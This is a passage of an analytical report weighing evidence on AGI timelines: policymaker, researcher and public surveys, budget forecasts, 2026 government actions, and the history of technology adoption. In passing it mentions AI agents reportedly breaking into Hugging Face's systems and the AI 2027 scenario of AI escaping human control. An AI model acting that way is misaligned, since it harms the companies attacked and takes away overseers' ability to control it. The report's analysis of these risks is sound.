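The result depends heavily on the people who didn't reply. At most 70 respondents named 2032 or earlier. Among all 350 people invited, the share expecting AGI by 2032 could range from about 20%, if everyone who didn't reply expects it later or never, to about 88%, if they all expect it by then. Neither extreme is plausible, but the survey alone can't establish whether most of the invited group expects AGI by 2032, let alone most of the government.

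The sample also covers a narrow range of government experience. Among respondents who had worked in government, 47% had served in the Defense Department, 36% in the State Department and 33% in the Executive Office of the President. Only 17%, or about 16 people, had served in Congress as members or staff. The published breakdown has no separate line for the Treasury or the Federal Reserve, where officials work on questions of economic growth.

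Seventeen respondents, about one in seven, answered the timeline question with dates in an impossible order, such as a 50% chance by 2035 but a 90% chance by 2033. The team kept their middle dates and discarded the other two. Two more respondents had reversed the order, which the team corrected. Errors this common suggest that some respondents were not used to thinking in percentiles, though their best guesses may still be sincere.

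The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, funded the report. In October 2025 it published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The Institute for Security and Technology says that its supporters do not determine its conclusions, and two of the report's four authors work at the Forecasting Research Institute. The funding may have influenced the choice of topics and perhaps, if participants knew about it, who agreed to take part. It seems less likely that it led respondents who expected 2045 to answer 2032.

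A more definite problem is that the institute has described one of its results inconsistently. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that the median respondent gave a 33% probability that AI will operate outside human control within ten years, with the middle half of answers ranging from 15% to 75%. On its web page, the institute instead says that 33% of respondents expected this to happen. According to Mauro's account of the launch, Tkeshelashvili said respondents were "very confident" of it, although the median respondent thought it twice as likely not to happen. The timeline figures aren't affected, but the full document is a safer source for quoting the survey.

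The survey's timing may also have affected the answers. It opened just after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, and closed just before the news that OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The same people might now give earlier dates, or give the same dates but worry more.

### Local officials in 2022 and 2023

An older survey of policymakers did include questions about the economy. For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 524 elected officials of American counties, towns and townships in spring 2022, and 504 a year later. ChatGPT came out between the two waves.

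Of the officials surveyed, 38% expected AI to make the US economy grow between 2025 and 2050, 24% expected it to make the economy shrink, 16% expected no effect, and 22% didn't know. The question set no minimum amount of growth, so the 38% includes anyone who expected a slight improvement. Even if all of them expected growth on the scale of an industrial revolution, which is very unlikely, they would still be a minority. The officials were more pessimistic about jobs in their own communities, where 48% expected losses and 17% expected gains.

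Support for regulating AI among the local officials surveyed rose from 56% in 2022 to 74% in 2023, and the share who thought AI's overall effect up to 2100 would be negative rose from 35% to 55%. Yet 52% said they felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. Many evidently wanted rules for a technology whose economic effects they couldn't predict. These answers are dated, and local officials' views in 2023 are a poor guide to senators' views in 2026, but they show why support for regulation shouldn't be treated as a forecast.

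### A count of Congress

Members of Congress rarely answer surveys about AGI, but they often speak publicly. In January 2026 one researcher used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to search the web for every sitting member's public statements on AI. GPT-4o then used the statements to score how seriously each member took AGI, how much they worried about human extinction, and how much they focused on competition with China. The researcher concluded that roughly 20 members take AGI seriously, about 4% of the 535 seats. The search found no substantial statements about AI from 151 members.

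The parties did not obviously differ in how seriously their members took AGI, but most of the members who seemed most worried about extinction were Democrats. Members of both parties talked about China.

The list of names shows that the count is noisy. It includes Eric Burlison, a Republican from Missouri, because he said that AI will probably be among the century's most consequential technological transformations. Someone who expected AI to matter about as much as the internet could say that. Dan Crenshaw, a Republican from Texas, is included mainly because in 2023 he interviewed Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on the dangers of AI, but interviewing someone doesn't necessarily mean agreeing with him.

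Some members who take the subject seriously gave no sign of expecting transformative AI soon. Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, expects a more intelligent species "in our lifetime", which could mean 2060. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat who is taking a master's degree in machine learning, argued that the risk of human extinction deserves attention "even if there's just a one in a 1000 chance". That view is compatible with believing that transformative AI is unlikely within ten years. The count therefore probably overstates the number of members who have publicly endorsed short timelines.

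The count may understate how many members privately take AGI seriously. A member who says nothing about it may never have thought about it, or may have decided that it would sound mad to voters. The models could also find only statements that were easy to search for on the web. The researcher checked the quotations and a sample of the scores and found few errors, but it seems that no second team of people has scored the same statements, which would show how much the count depends on one prompt.

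The count is also going out of date. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat who wasn't on the January list, wrote in November 2026 that Congress's top priority must be to rein in the leading AI companies, pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The same search would very likely find more than 20 members now, though few have gone as far as Ansari.

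### What budgets assume

Official growth forecasts commit governments to more than speeches do, because spending and borrowing plans depend on them. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the non-partisan agency that makes projections for Congress, expects growth to average 1.8% a year from 2027 to 2036 (*The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides*, 2026). That is lower than the 2.5% the median economist forecast for 2025–2029, partly because CBO expects low immigration to slow the growth of the labour force.

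CBO assumes that AI will add 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth from 2026 to 2036, according to *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. That makes the economy 1% larger in 2036, a size it would otherwise have reached about seven months later. Daron Acemoglu's estimate is slightly lower, at 0.07 points a year. CBO first included a specific figure for AI in its main projection in February 2026, according to Huxiu's *美国生产率增长非AI驱动，财政决策或存万亿级债务风险* (2026), a Chinese summary of an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington.

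The figure is small, but it matters to the Treasury because, by a rule of thumb in Huxiu's summary, a change of 0.1 percentage points in annual productivity growth changes the ten-year federal deficit by about $300 billion. The Washington analysts thought even this much optimism was premature, because they attributed the recent rise in US productivity to firms adjusting their workforces after the pandemic.

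CBO's longer projections rest on the same assumption. Vedomosti's *Ученые из США предупредили о фискальных рисках развития ИИ* (2026) describes a study by researchers at Harvard and the Brookings Institution that starts from CBO's forecast that federal debt will rise from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175% in 2056. That forecast includes the 0.1 points attributed to AI in the first decade. If growth reached 10% a year, the economy would outgrow most debts, unless interest rates rose as fast. The researchers therefore added four scenarios for AI's effect on jobs, incomes and debt.

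The Trump administration is more hopeful. It expects growth of 3.0% a year and wants lower interest rates partly because of AI. Lawder and Cowan reported for Reuters that Kevin Warsh, then the nominee to chair the Federal Reserve, had made the same case, and that CBO's small figure for AI undercut it. The disagreement matters for policy, but both sides expect fairly ordinary growth. After ten years at 3.0% the economy would be 34% larger, compared with 20% at 1.8%. Even the administration's figure is below the 3.3% a year that the median economist expects by 2029 if AI surpasses people at most tasks.

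Other official forecasts are similar. American Action Forum's *CBO Offers More Pessimistic View of Economy Than Other Forecasters* notes that the Federal Reserve's projections are also more optimistic than CBO's, but they cover only 2026 to 2028. The Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) found only small effects of AI on employment and productivity so far, though it accepts that AI looks like a general-purpose technology, one that raises productivity across the economy for many years. The paper does not represent the Fed's official view, and it describes the present.

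These numbers don't show that officials rule out transformative AI. CBO aims for the middle of the range of likely outcomes, so its projection, like a survey median, may not reflect small chances of very fast growth. Finance ministries also have good reason to be cautious with public money, because if they plan for a boom that doesn't come, they will have borrowed too much, which is a worse problem than an unexpected boom.

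### What governments did in 2026

Governments appear to treat AI as far more important in their actions on security than in their budgets. In its January 2026 AI strategy, quoted by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, the US Defense Department treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than using imperfectly aligned AI. In June, President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine the most advanced models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). In July, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a ban on AI making any decision to launch nuclear weapons.

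On 29 September, Trump and executives from Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed a one-page White House accord. The companies promised to monitor their models for dangerous abilities, set up internal teams to run the controls, hire outside auditors and create an independent board. The accord is voluntary and seems to have no legal force, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

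Five days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal policy and report within 120 days. In the announcement he said that many people think AI will affect human development more than the Industrial Revolution did (iDNES.cz, *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, 2026). That is close to the definition of transformative AI, but he attributed the opinion to others and gave no date.

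The force's name is no evidence either. On the day of the accord, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows. In American official documents, the phrase now covers even the chatbot that helps people find services on America.gov. Most references to superintelligence by American officials after September 2026 therefore shouldn't be counted as evidence that they expect it.

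The force's first assignments are more informative. It asked the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models, according to *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), a report from the partisan conservative site RedState. Growth and employment are not on that list. The force met the companies again in early December, and the companies agreed to have their internal teams and auditors in place by the end of the year and to convene the independent board by 31 January 2027.

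The United States and China have also started talking, and in September they announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reprints the two governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI". Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, noted that the first talks took place while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. That is a good reason not to infer his forecasts from his speeches.

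Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said that when Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the Chinese news agency Xinhua reported only a more general remark by Xi about keeping AI under human control. At a summit in the same city, Trump called AI "almost completely good" but said it needs watching.

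All of this shows that governments think AI is dangerous enough to need attention now, but it is weak evidence about what they expect of AI in ten years. After AI agents broke into real companies' systems, even a government that expected AI to improve no further would have had reason to want auditors. A senator might vote to keep AI away from nuclear launch decisions because she thinks it will soon be powerful, or because she thinks it is unreliable and will stay that way. In 2024 the European Parliament approved the EU's AI Act, which Hatz and colleagues call the world's most comprehensive AI law. A member who expected AI to add nothing to growth could still have voted for it to protect people from surveillance.

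### Is it a minority view among policymakers?

Most American national security specialists who already work on AI probably believe that AGI will arrive within ten years. Of those sampled, 80% put their best guess at 2035 or earlier, so even a fair amount of bias in the sample would leave a majority. It is not known whether most of them expect *transformative* AI by then, and their remarks about procurement give some reason to doubt it.

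Only a small minority of members of Congress say publicly that AGI is near. Their colleagues' private views are unknown. Saying that AGI is near wins few votes, so the share who believe it is probably higher than the share who say it, but it would have to be more than ten times the January figure to make a majority.

The view that transformative AI is near is hardly even a minority position in government plans and budgets, because both CBO and the White House base their central economic forecasts on growth in the ordinary range. Even if most officials came to expect AGI by 2032, CBO could leave its 1.8% growth forecast almost unchanged, provided its analysts agreed with the median economist about how such AI would affect growth.

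## What AI researchers, trained forecasters and the public expect

When a question sets a high bar for human-level AI, AI researchers' and skilled forecasters' central estimates fall after 2036, so short timelines are not the typical view among them either. Those estimates have been getting earlier, though, and a small group that studies the question full time now expects machines to take over AI research in 2027.

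### The LEAP panel

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, LEAP put the same questions about AGI to experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The experts include AI scientists, people in industry, economists and policy researchers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a demanding definition of AGI. The system must be commercially available and must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It may cost up to five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

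A system that outperformed nearly all lawyers, accountants and programmers but was only mediocre at diplomacy would fail this test. So would one that a company kept for its own researchers. The cost condition is lenient by comparison, since an AI could meet it while costing $250 for work that an accountant does for $50. A footnote to the same post defines AGI differently, as a commercial system that beats the *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, and leaves out cost. The definition in the main text is more detailed and is probably closer to what respondents saw.

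Panellists first gave the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. They then gave the year they expected this, assuming it happens. The median expert gave an 80% probability and the year 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster gave the same probability and the year 2047.

It is tempting to call 2050 the panel's date for AGI, but that leaves out the 20% chance that the panel won't agree on it this century. Including that chance gives

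0.8 × 25% = 20% by 2039, 0.8 × 50% = 40% by 2050, and 0.8 × 75% = 60% by 2065.

The probability is therefore below 20% for 2036 and reaches 50% only in about 2057. This calculation is rough because it combines medians from separate answers, but it leaves little doubt that the median expert does not hold short timelines.

Another question in the same survey comes closer to transformative AI because it concerns AI's effects. It uses the Technological Richter Scale, devised by the statistician Nate Silver, which ranks technologies by their impact on society. Credit cards are at Level 7, electricity at Level 8, agriculture at Level 9 and the rise of humans at Level 10. On average, experts gave AI a 35% chance of reaching Level 8 by 2040, 24% for Level 9 and 11% for Level 10. That implies about a one-in-three chance that AI will matter at least as much as agriculture by then. Superforecasters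 gave a slightly lower 31.5%. The institute's examples don't include the Industrial Revolution. If it belongs at Level 8 with electricity, part of the 35% for that level should also count towards the chance of transformative AI, which could bring the total above half.

One in three is well above 20%, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable because the first is a mean and the second comes from medians. Experts may also think that AI could remake society while still failing the AGI test in a few occupations.

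The institute had asked the same question about impact in a LEAP survey nine months earlier. Among people who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, but hardly changed for the public. Most people moved by less than a full level, while 15% raised their forecast and 11% lowered it by a full level or more.

The experts on the panel also disagree widely, which the medians don't show. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, cites a 2025 LEAP question about whether, by 2040, AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of unsolved questions in mathematics. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less.

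### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It published the fourth round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, but the respondents answered in December 2024. They gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article about the results. High-level machine intelligence means that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people.

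The equivalent date was 2061 in the first survey, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. Over eight years, the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18, and most of that drop came after the release of ChatGPT. These forecasts were conditional, at least in earlier rounds. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) notes that respondents had to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", such as a large war. Allowing for such disruption would push the dates back.

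The 2042 date also depends heavily on the question's wording, as in earlier rounds. When AI Impacts asked in 2024 about the automation of every occupation rather than every task, the 50% date was 2098.

In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues found that the gap was much smaller at the 10% level. The group asked about tasks gave a 10% chance by 2027, and the group asked about occupations gave a 10% chance by 2037. A plausible explanation for the difference is that "every task" brings to mind things computers already do, such as writing or translation, while "every occupation" makes people go through actual jobs until they reach one they can't imagine a machine doing, perhaps midwife or roofer, and then base their date on how hard that job would be to automate.

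If so, most researchers have no settled date in mind, only a general sense that the technology is powerful and improving, which they turn into a year when asked. The trend in their answers is more reliable than the dates themselves. The date for occupations has also moved earlier, from 2164 in 2022 to 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in 2024, so researchers now give earlier dates whichever question they answer.

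The respondents aren't a cross-section of people who work on AI. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and about 10% replied. Its researchers think employees of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less than they used to. The answers were 21 months old when the results came out. Because the forecast date has moved earlier with each round, a survey taken now would probably produce a date before 2042, though nobody can say how much earlier.

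The results are very different when the bar for AGI is lower. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews polled 103 people who had published or contributed to work on AI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks for which it wasn't trained. Some 22% said that AGI already exists, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years. In total, a majority of 66% thought that AGI, defined this way, was already here or at most five years away.

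The poll is small, and it is not clear how Cybernews found its respondents, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. Some of the answers also seem to conflict. More than half of the respondents said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough. Unless some skipped a question, at least 19 of the 103 respondents said this and also said that AGI exists or will exist within five years. They may expect the breakthrough soon, or they may not have thought much about it.

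### Those who expect it within a few years

The best-known forecasts that transformative AI is near come from the AI Futures Project, a small research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI. In 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development and soon escapes human control. The group revises its forecasts often and changed them substantially in 2026.

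At the start of 2026, the AI Futures Project expected fully autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), which relays a report by *The Guardian*. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, defines an automated coder as an AI so useful that the leading company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It shortened the dates only slightly.

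In November, the group made a much larger change. Its new forecast, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Quickly, There's No Time*, is that a "superhuman AI researcher", able to take over AI research itself, will probably arrive in 2027. Lifland's previous median was about 2030. The group also gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The 2027 forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, so the group's unconditional forecast should be later.

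The main reason for the change was a report by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and estimated that AI development there was moving roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI helped with the work. Few outsiders can check the estimate. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as commercially sensitive.

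Even in this community, 2027 is not the consensus date. According to Mother Jones, most people who worry about an AI takeover still think the most extreme dangers are a few years away, not a few months. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and thinks some of his peers are overreacting. The technology writer Ramez Naam rejects the forecasts more broadly. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he uses workplace data published by OpenAI and Google to argue that the tasks AI can handle are much shorter in real research than in tests.

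AI researchers agree more about whether AI will speed up its own development than about when. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), participants broadly agreed that AI would first help with programming, then take over parts of a project, and finally run whole research cycles by itself. All but two were comfortable discussing an "intelligence explosion" as a natural result, with each generation of AI quickly building a better one. They differed widely about when it would happen and how fast.

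Heads of AI companies have been less precise than the AI Futures Project. By 2024, Dario Amodei already expected transformative AI by 2027. In October 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that the company had an internal goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but might fail completely to reach it. A firm may sensibly set a goal it thinks it has only a 30% chance of reaching, so quoting this one as a prediction would be misleading.

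| Who, and when | What would have to happen | Forecast | Closest comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AI on sale beats 90th-percentile professionals in every non-physical occupation | 2050 if it happens before 2100, or about 20% by 2039 | AI Futures on white-collar work |
| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | 2047 if it happens before 2100 | LEAP experts |
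| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | AI matters at least as much as agriculture did | 35% by 2040, on average | Amodei |
| AI Impacts respondents, December 2024 | Machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2042 | Earlier rounds with the same wording |
| AI Impacts respondents, December 2024 | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2098 | Earlier rounds with the same wording |
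| Cybernews respondents, October 2026 | AI matches a well-trained person at a wide range of intellectual tasks | 66% of people say it exists or will within five years | None, because the bar is much lower |
| AI Futures, November 2026 | AI can take over AI research | Probably 2027, without a deliberate slowdown | Altman |
| AI Futures, November 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | LEAP experts |
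| Sam Altman, October 2025 | An automated AI researcher | A goal of March 2028 | AI Futures on AI research |
| Dario Amodei, by 2024 | Transformative AI | By 2027 | LEAP experts on AI's impact |

The most useful comparison is on office work, where the figures from LEAP's experts imply about a 20% chance by 2039 and AI Futures gives at least 35% by the end of 2027. The AI Futures forecast doesn't require the AI to be on sale or a panel to agree that it exists, which explains some of the gap. LEAP's experts also answered six months before METR published its report, and some of them would presumably give an earlier date now.

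But there was also a real disagreement about the pace of progress, which shows in the answers to a question with much less room for interpretation. LEAP asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person at least eight hours. The median expert gave a 50% chance of this by 2030, which is hard to reconcile with expecting AI to take over AI research in 2027. Superforecasters said 2028, much closer to AI Futures, and the public said 2037. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of just over three hours for a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, close to what the median expert had expected by the end of the year.

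### What the public expects

The most detailed recent evidence on what Americans expect comes from Anthropic, which sells AI. In August 2026, the polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 American adults for Anthropic, and the company asked 1,334 of its own staff most of the same questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 39% of the adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 91% of the staff.

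These answers are not forecasts of AGI, because a machine could make such a discovery in chemistry and still be unable to run an office. The questions about people's own jobs are more relevant. On average, American workers thought AI would be able to do 28% of their work by 2030, and only 5% thought it would be able to do 80% or more. Among Anthropic's staff, the average was 75%, and over half expected 80% or more.

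Anthropic staff and the public have similar views of what AI can do now. According to Tecnoandroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030*, about a quarter of each group said that AI can already design, carry out and publish a scientific study as well as a qualified professional. But nine in ten staff expected it to do so by 2027, compared with 38% of the public. Depending on the task, between 19% and 40% of the public said that AI would never do it, compared with at most 2% of staff.

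Familiarity with AI accounts for only part of this gap. Americans in computing, engineering and science thought AI would be able to do 33% of their work by 2030, and regular users of AI in those fields said 40%, still far below 75%. The rest of the gap could come from access to better models, from the sort of person who joins Anthropic, or from a stake in the company's success.

Sacher's team also fed people's answers into Anthropic's economic model to see what growth they implied. The model put US growth in 2030 at 5.4% for the median American adult's answers and 17.1% for the median Anthropic employee's, according to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the study. An economy growing at 17.1% would double in less than four and a half years. The employee figure is higher than the 10 to 15% that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has predicted.

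The public's 5.4% is the more surprising number. When Karger and colleagues asked the public directly about growth, the median answer was 2.4% a year for 2025–2029, and only 3.5% in the rapid scenario. Perhaps people don't work out what their beliefs about AI would mean for the economy. Or perhaps the model assumes that firms can turn saved time into extra output more easily than they really can, in which case the 5.4% is due more to the model than to the public's beliefs.

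Sacher and colleagues asked whether disagreement about AI's economic effects comes from beliefs about the technology or about the economy. Among both staff and the public, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong in each group. The researchers take this as a sign that the two groups don't have different theories of the labour market, which fits Cunningham's view that the dispute is about AI. The growth figures can't confirm that view, however, because the team used the same economic model for both groups, so only beliefs about AI could produce a difference between them.

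Another Morning Consult survey, of 7,613 adults in September, found that 44% expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, up from 39% in August, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*. A five-point rise is larger than chance would normally produce in samples of this size, so opinion may have shifted, but a small change in who answered could also have caused it. Morning Consult weighted its August sample to match the American population, but people who answer online polls may still be more comfortable with technology than others of the same age and education.

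Anthropic's role is another reason for caution, because it chose the questions and published the answers, and its value depends on what people expect of AI. Polls paid for by groups that campaign for limits on AI deserve the same suspicion. Anthropic's interest is a bigger problem for the staff survey than for the public one, since employees know what their employer hopes to achieve and some may own shares in it.

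### Worry is a poor guide to timing

Far more Americans worry about AI than expect it to take over most of their work soon. The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs* reports that 64% of the almost 52,000 people YouGov surveyed for Anthropic in late 2025 worried that AI would eliminate jobs. The least common worry on the list, at 27%, was a rogue AI destroying civilisation. A translator who has already lost clients to software has good reason to worry about jobs, whatever she thinks AI will be able to do in 2035.

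Researchers' worries are also a poor guide to their timelines. In the latest AI Impacts survey, the median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI would eventually cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, up from 5% in 2023. The question had no deadline, so a researcher who expects high-level machine intelligence in 2090 could give the same answer as one who expects it in 2030. Respondents also disagreed about the best pace of development, as 34% would feel most optimistic if AI developed faster over the next five years and 34% if it developed more slowly.

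People who expect faster AI progress are not always more worried about it. Superforecasters expect faster progress than the public does, but they are more optimistic about its effects. On LEAP's panel, 70% of superforecasters expect AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public. Anthropic's staff expect AI to be able to do three-quarters of their work by 2030, but they also seem relaxed about their immediate prospects, with 95% expecting the company to employ more people a year from now.

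## Past technologies and the argument that adoption takes decades

Economists who expect fast progress in AI but ordinary growth most often give slow adoption as the reason. Behind that answer is an argument from economic history:

1. Steam, electricity, computers and other general-purpose technologies took decades to raise productivity much.
2. AI is a general-purpose technology.
3. AI will spread through the economy about as slowly as the others did.
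4. So AI will take decades to raise productivity much.

People often leave out step 3, although most of the disagreement is about it. Someone can agree that electricity took forty years and that AI will be useful almost everywhere without agreeing that AI will also take forty years.

### How electricity reached the factory floor

In an American factory of the 1880s, a steam engine or water wheel turned steel shafts that ran the length of the ceiling, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, even if the work called for a different order. Devine (1983) explains in *From Shafts to Wires* that the shafts turned all day even when few machines were running, and that one breakdown could stop a whole room.

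Electric motors probably entered factories in 1883, and owners at first used them just to replace the steam engine. At a Connecticut textile mill in the 1890s, one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts and belts. The mill could now take its power from a dam upriver, but the weaving room worked as before.

The large gains came when each machine got its own electric motor. Without overhead shafts, a factory could be a light single-storey building with its machines arranged in the order the work required, and a manager could rearrange one department without stopping the others. Few factories worked this way before the 1920s. According to the economic historian Paul David (1990), electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power driving American factory machinery in 1899, and their share took roughly two more decades to reach half.

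Productivity followed the same timetable. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) found that total factor productivity (TFP) in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups, which suggests a common cause rather than a few lucky inventions.

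Owners waited so long mainly because their old factories still worked. Suppose a steam-driven mill costs $100 a day to run, and a new electric one would cost $80 a day to run plus $30 a day to pay off. The electric mill is the better design, but a sensible owner keeps the steam mill until it wears out or electricity gets cheaper. Electricity became cheaper after about 1914, when utilities built large power stations and connected them over wide areas.

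David and Wright think the technology explains only part of the surge. The First World War and then the immigration laws of 1921 and 1924 ended mass migration from Europe, and industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers hired more selectively, and workers changed jobs less often. The length of the delay therefore depended partly on politics and war, so we can't assume that AI will also take forty years.

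During the surge of the 1920s, TFP across the whole private economy rose by about 22%, or 2% a year. That is about twice the present American rate, but less than the three- to fivefold rise that Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal reportedly require of transformative AI. Faster adoption would have produced the same gain in fewer years, at nearly 7% a year over three years, for example, but growth would then have dropped back. Anyone who thinks AI is another electricity therefore has good reason to doubt that it will be transformative, even if firms adopt it quickly.

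### Computers and the Solow paradox

In July 1987, the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics" (quoted in Reed College's *Case of the Day*). Two years later, David suggested in *Computer and Dynamo* that computers might be going through the same delay as electric motors, though he warned that the parallel had many limits if taken literally.

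Productivity growth soon rose, in line with David's argument. Output per hour in American private business grew by 1.5% a year in the first half of the 1990s, then a percentage point faster from 1995 to 1998. Because David had published his argument before this happened, the rise supports it more strongly than it would support an explanation fitted to the data afterwards. But growth slowed around 2005, and smartphones did not visibly revive it.

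The computer example also shows how much the length of the delay depends on when the count starts. The boom came about 45 years after the first commercial computers but only about 20 years after the first personal ones. For AI, a twenty-year delay would end in 2032 if we count from the breakthrough in image recognition in 2012, and in 2042 if we count from the release of ChatGPT in 2022. A forty-year delay would end in 2052 or 2062. Only the first of these four dates falls within the next ten years, and the argument doesn't establish which one to use.

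### Why productivity can fall first

A firm that adopts a general-purpose technology has to redesign its work, train its staff and buy or build whatever else the technology needs, all of which costs money before it brings in any revenue. Suppose a firm's 100 employees produce $20 million of output a year, and the firm assigns ten of them to spend two years redesigning its work around AI. Annual output falls to $18 million for the same hours, so measured productivity drops by 10%. The redesign is valuable, but most of its value won't appear in the statistics. If the firm then produces $24 million a year with the same staff, measured productivity will rise by a third, although the true gain over the original $20 million is 20%.

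American factories had a similar dip. In Devine's figures, output per unit of capital fell by half between 1879 and 1919, then rose by about 50% in the following decade. Electricity can't explain the whole fall, because almost half of it had happened by 1889, when factories had few electric motors.

The dip makes weak productivity figures hard to interpret. A statistician in 1915 would have seen little effect of electricity in the data and could reasonably have concluded that the dynamo was overrated. But a disappointing technology would have produced equally weak figures, so weak figures today are not a sign that a boom is coming.

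### How long countries take to adopt a technology

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010), the best-known measurement of adoption lags, covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. It found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. The lags varied widely. An earlier version of the paper (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) reported an average of 47 years with a standard deviation of 39.

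The date when a technology first arrived in a country is often unknown, so economists estimate it from the shape of later growth. Use rises steeply just after a technology arrives and then levels off towards a steady trend. In simplified form,

log of use = constant + *a* × *t* + *b* × ln(*t* − year of invention − *D*),

where *t* is the year and *D* is the adoption lag. If the curve is still steep many years after the invention, the technology probably arrived late, and *D* is large.

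*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) applied a similar method to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average of 41 years. That average includes only the 57% of estimates that were both plausible and precise.

| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton-spinning machinery | 1779 | 117 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
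| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

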